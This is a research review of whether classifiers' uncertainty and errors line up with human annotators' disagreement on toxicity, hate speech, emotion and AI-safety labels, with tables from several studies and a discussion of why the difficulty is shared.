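A single classifier may be overconfident, so researchers have developed ways to get more realistic uncertainty estimates. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) tested three of them on about 24,000 Reddit comments, using nine categories from the GoEmotions dataset of emotion labels. The ensemble averaged the probabilities of five separately trained models. Monte Carlo dropout ran one model 100 times with random parts of the network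 switched off and averaged the results. Label smoothing trained the model on targets slightly less extreme than 0 and 1. The study compared these methods with ordinary training on majority labels and with training on soft labels, and averaged the results over three transformers.

| Method | Correlation with annotators' entropy | Error in detecting ambiguous comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 | 45.0% |
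| Label smoothing | 0.16 | 42.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 40.7% |
| Ensemble | 0.22 | 40.9% |
| Soft labels | 0.38 | 37.6% |

*The correlations are Pearson.*

For the last column, the researchers counted a comment as ambiguous if its annotators' entropy was above a fixed percentile, which included most comments with any disagreement. They then flagged the comments with the highest model uncertainty. Random flagging was wrong 51.5 percent of the time. Since 53.8 percent of the comments were ambiguous, flagging every comment would have been wrong 46.2 percent of the time, little worse than the 45.0 percent for ordinary training. The other methods were better, but none would be reliable enough to identify individual contested comments. The correlations were similar for film reviews and lower for hate speech posts, except with soft labels.

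The correlations are weak partly because the comments had an average of only 2.8 labels each, too few to measure disagreement well. If the reliability of annotators' entropy were 0.3, for example, correcting for it would raise the ensemble's correlation from 0.22 to about 0.40. Alies and colleagues do not report this reliability, so the true correlations could be considerably stronger than those in the table.

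The five pairs of emotions that annotators most often split on, such as annoyance and disapproval, were all among the pairs that the baseline model most often confused. This overlap is compatible with a correlation of 0.08 for individual comments, because annotators may split on one comment expressing annoyance while the model mislabels another.

The method also affects which items look uncertain. Alies and colleagues listed the 100 most uncertain film-review sentences for each of the three methods, and only 18 sentences appeared on all three lists. An investigator choosing posts for review would therefore get a largely different selection depending on the method.

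A model can match annotators' votes more closely but rank items by disagreement less accurately. Label smoothing brought the emotion probabilities closer to the annotators' votes than the ensemble did on two of three distance measures, but its correlation with their disagreement was lower. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* treats distance and correlation as separate tests. Distance is the better test if the platform wants to estimate how many people would object to a post, but correlation is enough if it only wants to know which posts are more contested.

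Image classification gives similar results with more labels per item. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested eight models on two datasets. On 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 51 labels each, the correlations between a single model's uncertainty and the entropy of the annotators' labels were 0.24 to 0.35. On 3,572 faces, with up to ten labels each for facial expression, they were 0.41 to 0.55. The face models were trained on majority votes and the animal and vehicle models on single labels, which may explain some of the difference.

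All eight models agreed on 78 percent of the photographs that divided annotators, but a photograph counted as dividing people if even one annotator dissented. If each of 51 annotators slips 1 percent of the time, about 40 percent of completely clear photographs will have at least one dissenting vote, so some of the mismatch may come from slips. Slips are a less likely explanation for the results on faces. Singh and Pakrashi selected the half of the faces on which the models' average confidence was above 0.95. Annotators' entropy was still 0.156 on these faces, compared with 0.247 on the full set, so selecting confident predictions removed only about a third of the disagreement.

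Disagreement among the models was more useful for predicting their errors. Among the faces that annotators disagreed about, most of the models were wrong on 36 percent of the faces the models also disagreed about, but on only 9 percent of the faces they agreed on. A platform could use disagreement among models to find likely errors, even though it is a poor substitute for asking several people.

### Choosing an indicator

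An investigator needs a reference-dependent indicator to determine whether the classifier is wrong. A reference-free indicator is better for determining whether the classifier is uncertain, because errors in the gold label cannot affect that indicator.

| Question | Indicator | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier miss the harmful posts that people miss? | Its errors at the platform's actual cutoffs | Expert labels |
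| Are contested posts harder for the classifier to learn? | Gold-label confidence on held-out posts | Gold labels from a separate panel |
| Is the classifier undecided where people disagree? | Output entropy | Several votes per post, but no gold label |
| Which unlabeled posts would probably divide people? | Average output entropy of an ensemble | Many votes on a sample, to test the indicator first |

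For the third question, the investigator should measure the classifier that the platform uses. An ensemble may give a higher correlation, but the platform doesn't use the ensemble's uncertainty to decide which posts go to a reviewer. Conformal set size is less suitable when the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", because it can only be 0, 1 or 2 and may be 0 for the most uncertain posts.

Estimating joint misses requires knowing how many harmful posts get low scores, which cannot be determined from the classifier's uncertainty. To find out, the investigator needs expert labels for a random sample of the posts that the classifier confidently passes.

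## What the comparison shows on toxicity, hate speech and safety labels

Much of the evidence so far comes from language inference. On toxic and hateful posts, classifiers also fit contested items less well and make more errors on them. Their uncertainty is a weaker predictor of which posts people disagree about, and it seems to work best when the classifiers were trained on labels from the same pool of annotators. Nearly all of this research covers social media posts, with very little on harmful requests to AI systems.

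### Gold-label confidence on offensive posts

*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* applied dataset cartography to three collections of posts. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each collection's aggregated labels for five epochs, then correlated the model's confidence in the gold label with the share of annotators who chose the majority label. They repeated the analysis with DisCo, a model that predicts an individual annotator's label from the post and the annotator's identity.

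| Dataset | Posts | Labels per post | Labels | RoBERTa | DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 10,440 | 5 | Offensive or not | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 45,318 | 3.2 | Meant to offend or not | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 2.3 | Hateful, neutral or supportive | 0.45 | 0.51 |

*Pearson correlations between gold-label confidence and annotators' agreement.*

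RoBERTa's correlations are close to those Mickus and colleagues found on SNLI and well above their figures for MNLI. As in their study, part of the correlation probably arises because agreement and the gold label are not independent. In the first two datasets, the votes used to measure agreement also decide the gold label. In Measuring Hate Speech, the gold label comes from a Rasch-type score that combines ratings of ten aspects of each post, but the same two or three people whose agreement is measured supply those ratings.

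The link was slightly stronger with DisCo, which learns from every vote. It should have been weaker if low confidence came only from discarding minority votes. But the two columns are not directly comparable, because DisCo has a separate confidence for each annotator's label, and these are lower on average for contested posts almost by definition. For example, if DisCo ignored the annotator's identity and always gave the majority label a probability of 0.9, its average confidence would be 0.9 on a unanimous post and 0.58 on a post with a three-to-two vote.

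The researchers also looked at posts on which RoBERTa's confidence in the majority label was below 0.5. On these posts, DisCo was more confident in the minority labels than in the majority ones, which they take as a sign that it learned something useful from the discarded votes. For the two datasets with only two labels, a simpler explanation is that RoBERTa already favored the minority label on these posts, and a second model given the same text would probably favor it too.

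Some of these posts had the wrong gold label. In Measuring Hate Speech, a homophobic post that ended "burn in hell" had the aggregated label "supportive". DisCo also had trouble learning individual annotators' views in that dataset, where each annotator labeled only 17 posts on average. It confidently learned more than one label for only about 12 percent of the posts on which annotators disagreed.

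### More errors without more uncertainty

Low confidence in the gold label can mean that a classifier is undecided or that it confidently prefers another label. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, a study of cyberbullying, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) found that annotator disagreement was much more strongly linked to classifier errors than to indecision. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that a majority of five annotators had judged to be cyberbullying, and trained models to grade each as mild, moderate or severe. All five annotators chose the same grade for only 4.1 percent of the comments. The researchers scored each comment with a model that had not been trained on any comment from the same thread.

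The models' confidence in their preferred grade had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.12 with the entropy of the annotators' votes. As a detector of contested comments, output entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The error rate, however, was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones. (A comment counted as contested if no grade received at least four of the five votes, which was true of about three quarters of them.)

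Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that the link with errors is partly mechanical, because close votes make the gold label unreliable. The link with uncertainty may be weak partly because the sample leaves out comments that most annotators found harmless, so it contains few easy ones, and because entropy calculated from five votes is a noisy measure. A study of all Instagram comments might find a stronger correlation.

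Overconfidence does not seem to be the main problem. When the researchers adjusted the models' probabilities to match the distribution of annotators' votes, the probabilities became much more realistic on average, but the correlation rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. Applying the same formula to every comment can correct the general level of confidence, but it does little to change which comments look most uncertain.

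### Panels of predictions

A model can predict how several people would vote and use the split among the predictions as its measure of uncertainty. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labeled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The main version of the model processes the text once and has a separate output layer for each annotator, so it predicts all 18 votes for each post. The researchers measured uncertainty by multiplying the share of "hateful" predictions by the share of "not hateful" ones, which gives 0 for a unanimous prediction and 0.25 for an even split.

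This measure followed real disagreement more closely than either the output probability of a classifier trained on majority votes or Monte Carlo dropout. The paper shows most of the correlations only in a graph, but it reports that a separate model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly reached a correlation of 0.47, and that the models that predict each annotator's labels separately did about as well. A platform that wants to find contested posts may therefore not need to know who gave each label. Separate predictions also did better than the other two measures on six emotions in Reddit comments, except for joy in the full dataset.

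The 18 predictions were also more split when the model was wrong, especially when it raised a false alarm. The split averaged 0.049 when the model matched the annotators' majority and 0.170 when it did not. For harmless posts that the model called hateful, the average was 0.199, about the same as a 13-to-5 vote. Hateful posts that the model missed averaged 0.141, but some had high uncertainty and others had low, so sending uncertain posts to a reviewer would catch many of the first group and few of the second.

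The predicted votes were sometimes split on posts that people found clear. Every annotator who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 44 percent of the predicted votes were for "hateful", so the model classified it as not hateful. A measure of uncertainty would have helped to catch this error, but it would have overstated how much the annotators disagreed.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between annotator disagreement and a score from a panel of five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, a language model, on 1,000 posts from Measuring Hate Speech. The panel was not trained on human votes, so this figure does not measure the uncertainty of a trained classifier. Each copy was given different instructions, such as to concentrate on preventing harm or on protecting free expression. It then decided whether to keep or remove each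 post and wrote a justification. The researchers put each post into one of four categories, according to whether at least four copies agreed and whether the justifications were similar. They do not give a formula for turning the four categories into the score.

Two of their simpler measures are closer to those in earlier studies. Annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.34 with the entropy of the five votes and 0.26 with the confidence a single copy stated. Adding the justifications therefore helped somewhat. Posts on which the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions had the most human disagreement on average.

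The copies split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that sent every split to a reviewer would be sending most of the posts it checked. The copies also needed different instructions, because with identical ones the categories were no better at finding contested posts than the similarity of the justifications alone. The method seems to detect posts where the decision depends on a moderator's priorities, which is one reason people disagree. Wawer and Chudziak point out that it cannot distinguish this cause of disagreement from missing context or careless annotation.

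### Training on the same raters' labels

The sharpest differences between systems come from Civil Comments, a large set of comments from news sites that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, used 142,658 of these comments, deliberately including many on which raters were divided. The paper mainly studied an inexpensive commercial model, which it calls System One, that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. The model's uncertainty was slightly worse than guessing at identifying the quarter of comments with the most disagreement among raters (AUROC 0.46).

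The model greatly overestimated toxicity, so it was most confident on many of the comments that divided people. In a random sample of comments, when the model gave a score of 0.97, an average of only 49 percent of raters agreed that the comment was toxic. A score of 0.5, which looks undecided, corresponded to about 24 percent. By contrast, Yadav trained a simple classifier on the majority labels, using words and word pairs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting disagreement among raters.

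Yadav then compared six systems on 435 comments that all six had scored. Perspective is Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, Detoxify is an open-source equivalent with versions trained on different datasets, and HateBERT is a language model adapted to abusive text. The last two systems in the table are general models.

| System | Known to have trained on Civil Comments | AUROC for toxicity | AUROC for disagreement |
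|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | Yes | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Perspective | Yes | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| HateBERT | Yes | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Detoxify, original version | No (Wikipedia comments) | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| System One | No | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The top three systems may have trained on the comments in the test and memorized the raters' labels. Training on the corpus also teaches a system what these raters tend to call toxic, which would help it with new comments from the same sites. Memorized labels would help only on this test, but a platform could get the other advantage by training on its own annotators' labels.

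Some of the evidence suggests that the advantage is real. The word-based classifier reached 0.70 even though Yadav scored each comment with a version not trained on it. The original version of Detoxify did better than the general models, though it was trained on comments from another site. But the 0.70 comes from the full set, where results are not comparable with those on the 435 comments. System One, for example, scored 0.46 on one set and 0.56 on the other. A clean test would be to train each system on part of Civil Comments and evaluate it on the rest.

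The small sample also makes these results uncertain. If about a quarter of the 435 comments count as contested, each disagreement figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. With that margin, System One is hard to distinguish from guessing, and the original Detoxify does not clearly belong with the systems above or below it. All six systems rank in the same order in both AUROC columns, so the ability to detect disagreement may largely follow from predicting these raters' majority accurately.

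Yadav got better results from System One by asking it six narrower questions, about severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. The average entropy of the six answers predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.75 on the full set. On the 435 comments, this measure did better than the ordinary score for both general models but worse for Perspective and both versions of Detoxify.

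The choice of questions mattered a lot. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person, reached only 0.52, although one might expect people to disagree about them. Every set of three from the original six did better. Those six match the categories that the Civil Comments raters judged, so the measure may depend on how this dataset was designed.

It did not carry over to 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, where its AUROC was 0.52. System One's toxicity scores still correlated at 0.79 with the comments' severity, so a general failure to understand the comments is an unlikely explanation. Yadav suggests that the six questions no longer matched what annotators disagreed about. This is plausible, but noise in the votes could also have contributed. Yadav got the same result with a finer measure of disagreement, but that cannot make up for having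 few annotators per comment. The five-copy panel detected disagreement better on its own sample from this corpus, where the entropy of its votes had an AUROC of 0.66, so disagreement in the corpus was probably at least partly predictable.

### Contested posts and costly errors

Even a perfect detector of disagreement might be the wrong way to choose which posts to send to a reviewer. Yadav assumes a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review. The share of raters who call a comment toxic serves as the probability that it is toxic. The expected penalties are then as follows.

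| Raters who call the comment toxic | Leave it up | Remove it | Send it to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Reviewing the evenly split comment gives the same expected loss as removing it automatically. Reviewing the second comment lowers the expected loss by 0.30, although raters disagree about it less. The reduction is largest when one rater in six calls a comment toxic, because leaving it up and removing it then have equal expected losses.

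In Yadav's simulation, referring the comments with the highest average entropy across the six questions cost almost as much as referring comments at random. Referring those with scores nearest 0.5 cost clearly less. That advantage was something of a coincidence, because a score of 0.5 from System One corresponds to about 24 percent of raters, which is near one in six. After Yadav corrected the scores to match the raters, referring comments near 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing at random. A platform with realistic probabilities should instead calculate the expected cost of each action and refer the comments on which a mistake would cost most.

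The result also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Yadav tried 15 combinations, and the ordinary score did better in 12 of them. The six-question measure did better only when missing a toxic comment was treated as just twice as bad as removing a harmless one. The calculation also gives no value to having a person decide a contested case. With these weights, software could remove every comment that splits raters evenly, and many users would object if those comments were political.

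Bisharat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different measure of success. When their model referred the 30 percent of comments it was least confident about, it graded 77.0 percent of the rest correctly. Also using the annotators' actual disagreement to choose which comments to refer raised this only to 77.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When half the comments were referred, the gain was larger, from 79.7 to 82.8 percent, but part of it came from removing the comments with the least reliable gold labels from the test.

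Both studies score the automatic decisions against the annotators' votes, and neither measures how often a reviewer would classify the referred comments correctly. A reviewer who tends to make the same errors as the annotators would add less protection than these figures imply.

### Equally accurate classifiers that conflict

A classifier's errors also depend partly on chance during training. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. For 34 percent of test posts from four datasets, at least two of these versions gave conflicting answers. The figure was 24 percent for 16 versions of a second classifier.

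These percentages overstate how often two versions would conflict, since each additional version can only increase the number of posts with a conflict. On average, two versions of the first classifier disagreed on 8.3 percent of posts, and two versions of the second disagreed on 6.9 percent. On a typical post with a conflict, about five of the 35 versions differed from the other 30. Conflicts would probably also be less common on ordinary posts, because several of the datasets were designed to be difficult. The published model was right on 83 percent of test posts from the dataset it had trained on, but on only 58 to 68 percent from the other three.

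Gomez and colleagues then used two datasets that include individual annotators' votes, Measuring Hate Speech and a set of Wikipedia comments. Versions of both classifiers disagreed with one another more often on posts where at least one annotator had dissented. The training data contained no information about these dissents, so something in the posts themselves probably made them hard for both people and classifiers.

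The versions also conflicted on posts that annotators had judged unanimously. Random seeds don't affect people, so a miss that occurs in only some versions is less likely to be one that people share. However, a unanimous vote from a few annotators is weak evidence that a post is clear. Some of these posts would probably have divided a larger group of annotators, so the study may overstate how often the classifiers conflicted on posts that are easy for people.

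*Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (Yang, 2024) gives more direct but much weaker evidence that people and classifiers find different posts difficult. Yang trained a classifier on labels from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, reread some of the posts where it disagreed with the annotators, and sided with the classifier on 70 percent of them. The annotators had mislabeled some long posts, and the classifier had missed some short ones with obvious racial slurs. These are one researcher's judgments, so they suggest a pattern worth testing but can't show how common it is.

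### Harmful requests to AI systems

Companies that offer AI systems often use guard models, which are classifiers that check users' requests and the system's replies for harm. There is little evidence on whether guard models fail on the items that people disagree about, partly because their training data have few labels per item, which makes disagreement hard to measure. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which describes a varied set of conversations for training guard models, reports at least three labels per item and agreement of about 74 percent. Each conversation's label is the majority vote. If that vote is "unsafe", a group of language models decides whether the reply itself was harmful, so some labels do not come directly from people.

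Yadav included five guard models in the test on 435 news comments, but scored them only for accuracy. Their AUROC for toxicity ranged from 0.57 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.83 for the smaller version of ShieldGemma, all below every specialized toxicity classifier. Yadav attributes this to guard models being designed to flag clear violations of a safety policy, not to rank comments by how rude people find them. The result is a reason not to use guard models as general comment moderators, but it is weak evidence of how they perform on dangerous requests.

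One comparison suggests that disguised requests are harder for software than for people. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. The new labels matched the originals for 72.5 percent of the prompts. Among adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful purpose behind innocent wording, 18.7 percent changed from "safe" to "harmful", compared with 7.0 percent of ordinary prompts. The paper suggests that the disguise misled the automated labelers behind the original dataset more than it misled people. Without expert labels, though, the annotators may also have been too suspicious of prompts that looked like tricks.

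In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was from 0 to 100, which is enough raters to measure disagreement well. Disagreement was higher for prompts with intermediate to high levels of harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts because, they argue, ordinary safety datasets contain too many obvious cases. They also found that adapting safety models to individual people improved predictions of those people's ratings. This finding doesn't show whether a guard model makes more errors on the prompts that divide people.

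DICES is a dataset of chatbot conversations in which annotators rated the safety of the chatbot's replies. One part has 350 conversations. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), 123 people rated each of them, and safety experts supplied a separate gold label. That study found that some annotators called a reply unsafe if it changed the subject without refusing the user's request. The other part has 990 conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question according to *SimBench* (2025).

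According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), each rater answers 16 detailed questions about a conversation in the smaller part of DICES and 24 in the larger, and a single "yes" counts as an overall judgment that the conversation is unsafe. If raters answered "yes" by mistake on 1 percent of questions, and these mistakes were independent, about 15 percent of raters would appear to call a harmless conversation unsafe after 16 questions, and about 21 percent after 24. Investigators should therefore measure disagreement on the separate questions as well as on the overall ratings.

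The smaller part of DICES would suit a first test of a guard model because it has many votes on each conversation and expert labels that do not depend on those votes. An investigator could run the model on all 350 conversations, correlate its output entropy with the raters' disagreement, and count its errors against the expert labels. A correlation of 0.3 would have a 95 percent interval of about 0.20 to 0.39, narrow enough to show whether a link exists. The number of conversations that experts consider unsafe would limit how precisely the investigator could compare the model's misses with people's.

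## Finding out why difficulty is shared

Classifiers make more errors on posts that annotators disagree about. This overlap can have several causes, which need different remedies. The annotators may have given the classifier wrong labels, or the post may be ambiguous. Surface features, such as length or emotional tone, may also make a post hard for both people and classifiers to label. Asking new people to relabel the same posts helps to tell these causes apart.

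### What relabeling would show

Label errors include unlucky votes and shared misreadings. If a panel of five happened to vote three to two against what most people think, a new panel will probably reverse the label. The new label will often match the classifier's answer, which may have looked like an error before. Shared misreadings are harder to correct. Five new annotators who don't know the coded slur about fruit will also call the post harmless, so the label will change only if someone who knows the code reviews it.

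Ambiguity should survive relabeling. "Someone should shut that referee up for good" would probably divide a new panel too, however carefully its members read.

Surface features are harder to identify as the cause of shared difficulty. Suppose a fan writes a long rant about ticket prices, with one threat in the ninth paragraph. Some annotators never reach it, and the classifier gives it little weight among so many harmless sentences. New annotators working at the same speed would disagree again, just as they would on an ambiguous post, but they would agree if they had more time or saw the paragraph on its own.

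| Cause | Similar people relabel the post | Better-informed or more careful people relabel it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky vote | The label often changes | The label often changes |
| Shared misreading | The same wrong label returns | The label changes |
| Ambiguity | They split again | They still split, unless context settles the meaning |
| Surface features | They split again | They agree |

### Errors that come from the labels

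Suppose a share q of all possible annotators would give a post the less popular of two labels. The chance that a panel of five picks that label by majority vote, making it the gold label, is 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵, where the terms are the chances of three, four and five votes for it. This chance is 32 percent for a post that splits people 60/40 and under 1 percent for one that splits them 90/10.

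| Split among all possible annotators | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 21 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 35% | 32% | 17% |
| 70/30 | 22% | 16% | 3% |
| 80/20 | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 90/10 | 3% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

*Chance that the panel's majority contradicts the majority of all possible annotators.*

These errors are therefore concentrated in contested posts. If 900 posts split people 90/10 and 100 split them 60/40, panels of five will produce about 8 wrong labels among the 900 and 32 among the 100. "Wrong" here means only that the label contradicts most people, who may be mistaken about the policy.

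Even a classifier that never errs can look worse on contested posts, because chance is more likely to give the majority vote to the wrong label there. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. Two language models trained on the majority labels, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, were wrong on 30 to 45 percent of the comments that divided the annotators and on 9 to 23 percent of the unanimous ones.

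If every comment split the population 80/20 and a model always gave the more popular answer, the model would appear to fail far more often on contested comments, even though every comment was equally hard. When three annotators split two to one, the majority would hold the less popular view 20 percent of the time. When all three agreed, they would hold it only 1.5 percent of the time. With three votes per comment, nobody can say how much of the real gap arises this way.

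Slips probably explain only a minority of the splits in this dataset. The annotators saw 96 comments a second time and repeated their earlier decision in 93.4 percent of cases. If every change came from an independent slip, each annotator would slip on about 3.4 percent of comments, and three such annotators would split on about 10 percent of otherwise clear comments. The annotators split on 34 percent, so most of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences between them.

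Wrong labels can also cause a classifier to make errors that people don't make. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov use the term "hard case bias" for errors on easy items caused by hard training items. Their worst-case figure is 1 percent of easy items, for a training set with 8,500 easy items and 1,500 hard items labeled by coin toss. Among the hard items, one label can outnumber the other by about 77, which is two standard deviations. If the hard items sit in a narrow band near the correct boundary between the labels, moving the boundary past the band removes up to 77 training errors. The move can therefore reduce the total number of training errors even if it misclassifies nearly 77 easy items. With a million training items, the same calculation gives about 0.1 percent.

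The exception is the voted perceptron, an older method that adjusts its boundary after each mistake. More data does not help it, because hard items far from the boundary cause large adjustments. In a simplified model of the algorithm, the resulting error rate on easy items never shrinks to zero. Current classifiers may have a similar weakness, since they usually train with a loss that also penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but the proof does not cover them. Hard case bias reduces the overlap between human and classifier difficulty because the extra errors fall on items that people find easy.

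Pavlovic and colleagues provide a clear case of a classifier learning mistakes from its labels. They used two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of artificial digits that a neural network had made by blending two digits. Another model had labeled the blends. They then recruited 480 people to relabel the images, with about six people per image. The majority's new label differed from the original for about 3 percent of the handwritten digits and 33 percent of the blends.

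A small network trained on the other model's labels matched those labels on 88 percent of the test blends that people disagreed about. It matched the majority human answer on only 56 percent of the same kind of image. The network had learned its labels well, but those labels often did not match what people saw.

Training on people's majority labels instead raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points on blends that people agreed about, but by only 1 to 4 points on contested ones. When labels come from human votes, the wrong ones should fall mostly on contested items, but here many were on images that people found clear. A platform that uses a language model to label its training posts could introduce similar errors.

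### Ambiguity in the item

If the text itself is ambiguous, a model that learned little or nothing from these annotators should still make more errors on it. GPT-5.6 Terra was given only the definition of sexism and a few labeled examples, yet it too made more errors on contested comments. This supports ambiguity as a cause, although chance errors in the annotators' votes could produce the same pattern.

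The same comments can be hard for both kinds of model, but the models' errors went in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly raised false alarms. It called 51 to 59 percent of comments sexist when only one of the three annotators had done so. The trained models missed 31 to 56 percent of the comments that two annotators had called sexist.

Some of this difference comes from what the trained models learned from their labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra raised. Thirty-five were religious or modesty advice, such as a comment that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, and all three annotators had judged 23 of those not sexist. The trained models had learned the annotators' standard. If a platform's policy counted such comments as sexist, reviewers with the same standard and a classifier trained on their labels would both miss them.

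Pavlovic and colleagues tested the role of the labels more directly by changing the training target but keeping the images the same. They trained three small networks on each target and correlated the networks' confidence in the label with the share of annotators who were unsure.

| Training target | Handwritten digits, three networks | Blended digits, one network |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | −0.62 to −0.71 | −0.72 |
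| People's majority labels | −0.34 to −0.47 | −0.38 |
| Another model's labels | – | −0.10 |

*Spearman correlations. The last column is for a network with two hidden layers.*

Majority labels do not record who was unsure, so the correlation in the second row must come from the images or from unreliable labels on the difficult ones. The correlation nearly disappeared when the network was trained on the other model's labels, which suggests that it depends on labels that reflect how people see the images, and not on visible ambiguity alone.

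The soft-label figures may partly reflect memorization. One network trained on majority labels gave the gold label an average probability of 0.96 on contested handwritten digits, but its accuracy on contested test digits was only about 74 percent. The correlations were therefore probably computed on training images, and the soft-label networks had already been trained on people's votes for those images. Memorization is not the whole explanation, because soft-label networks also came much closer to people's votes on contested test images.

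The researchers chose images to cover easy, ambiguous and hard cases, which gives higher correlations than a random sample would. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and reading a blurred 4 has little in common with recognizing a veiled threat. A follow-up on small photographs produced similar-looking data maps, but the researchers did not report correlations for it.

A model can detect ambiguity only if the item contains some sign of it. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) explored this by adding temperature scaling to models trained on soft labels. Temperature scaling makes a model's probabilities flatter or sharper by rescaling its raw scores. The usual method applies one number to the whole dataset after training. The paper's version learns separate numbers for each item during training, so a model can flatten its probabilities on an item that looks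 uncertain, which also reduces that item's influence on training.

| Task | Main source of disagreement | Accuracy without scaling | Accuracy with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor photographs | Labels that overlap | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | Linguistic ambiguity | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Whether a phrase introduces something new | Ambiguity and careless annotators | 93.0% | 93.0% |
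| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | Blurry images | 66.6% | 63.9% |
| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | Annotators' political outlook | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The outdoor photographs benefited because the network can detect when "inside city" and "tall building" both apply to a single picture, but whether a liberal and a conservative will disagree about a tweet depends on the readers as well as the text. The blurry photographs don't fit this explanation, since a network can presumably detect blur. The evidence on misogyny is also thin. The test set had 145 tweets, so the drop in accuracy amounts to one or two tweets, although the model's probabilities also moved further from the annotators' votes. Each source of disagreement was tested on only one or two datasets, so other differences between the tasks could explain the results.

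### Length, complexity and emotional tone

Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, tested whether the same features make a text hard for both people and models. They used tweets and Reddit posts labeled for moral themes such as care and fairness, and arguments labeled for human values such as politeness. They measured each text's complexity, emotional tone, word choice, and signs of irony or storytelling, then used these features to predict how much annotators disagreed.

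The features explained 18 percent of the variation in disagreement on the tweets, 10 percent on the Reddit posts and 3 percent on the arguments. Complexity was the most important group of features in each dataset, and annotators generally disagreed more on texts with more sentences. Emotional tone came second on the tweets and arguments and nearly matched complexity on the Reddit posts, but its effects were inconsistent. Positive language was associated with more disagreement about human values and less about moral themes. Annotators disagreed more about moral themes in texts with irony and less in texts with stories or personal experiences.

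Complexity and tone were also the most important features for the models' uncertainty. On the arguments, the features explained 5 to 16 percent of the variation in that uncertainty, compared with 3 percent for people.

These percentages limit how much of the overlap the measured features can explain. The features' contribution to a correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two explained shares. On the Reddit posts, the features explained 10 percent of the variation in annotators' disagreement and 18 percent of the variation in the uncertainty of a Flan-T5 language model trained on majority labels. Their contribution is therefore at most about 0.13, while the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty was 0.35, so most of the overlap must come from something else. The limit is approximate here because it applies to Pearson correlations, and Falk and Lapesa used Spearman.

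Even when people and classifiers respond to length in the same way, the labels may be the reason. On the arguments, models trained on majority labels were less uncertain about longer texts, whereas people were more uncertain. Models whose training reflected the annotators' disagreement were also more uncertain about longer texts. Those models may have learned from the votes that people disagree about long arguments, even if length itself did not make the arguments harder to classify. To show that length causes difficulty, an investigator would have to shorten a text without changing its meaning and see whether people and the classifier both do better.

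### Training a classifier to show doubt

*Distributions In, Distributions Out (2025)* argues for training on soft labels. When people persistently disagree, the distribution of their votes is a better estimate of each label's probability than any single vote. A model trained on that distribution should be uncertain where people are divided. Falk and Lapesa's results for RoBERTa support this, though the gain varied.

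| Dataset | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reddit posts | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Tweets | 0.51 | 0.54 |

*Spearman correlations between annotators' entropy and the model's.*

The comparison may understate the benefit, because the majority-label results come from an ensemble of five models, which usually gives better uncertainty estimates than a single model. On the tweets, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. Soft labels did not improve the models' decisions, and agreement with the majority label fell slightly on all three datasets.

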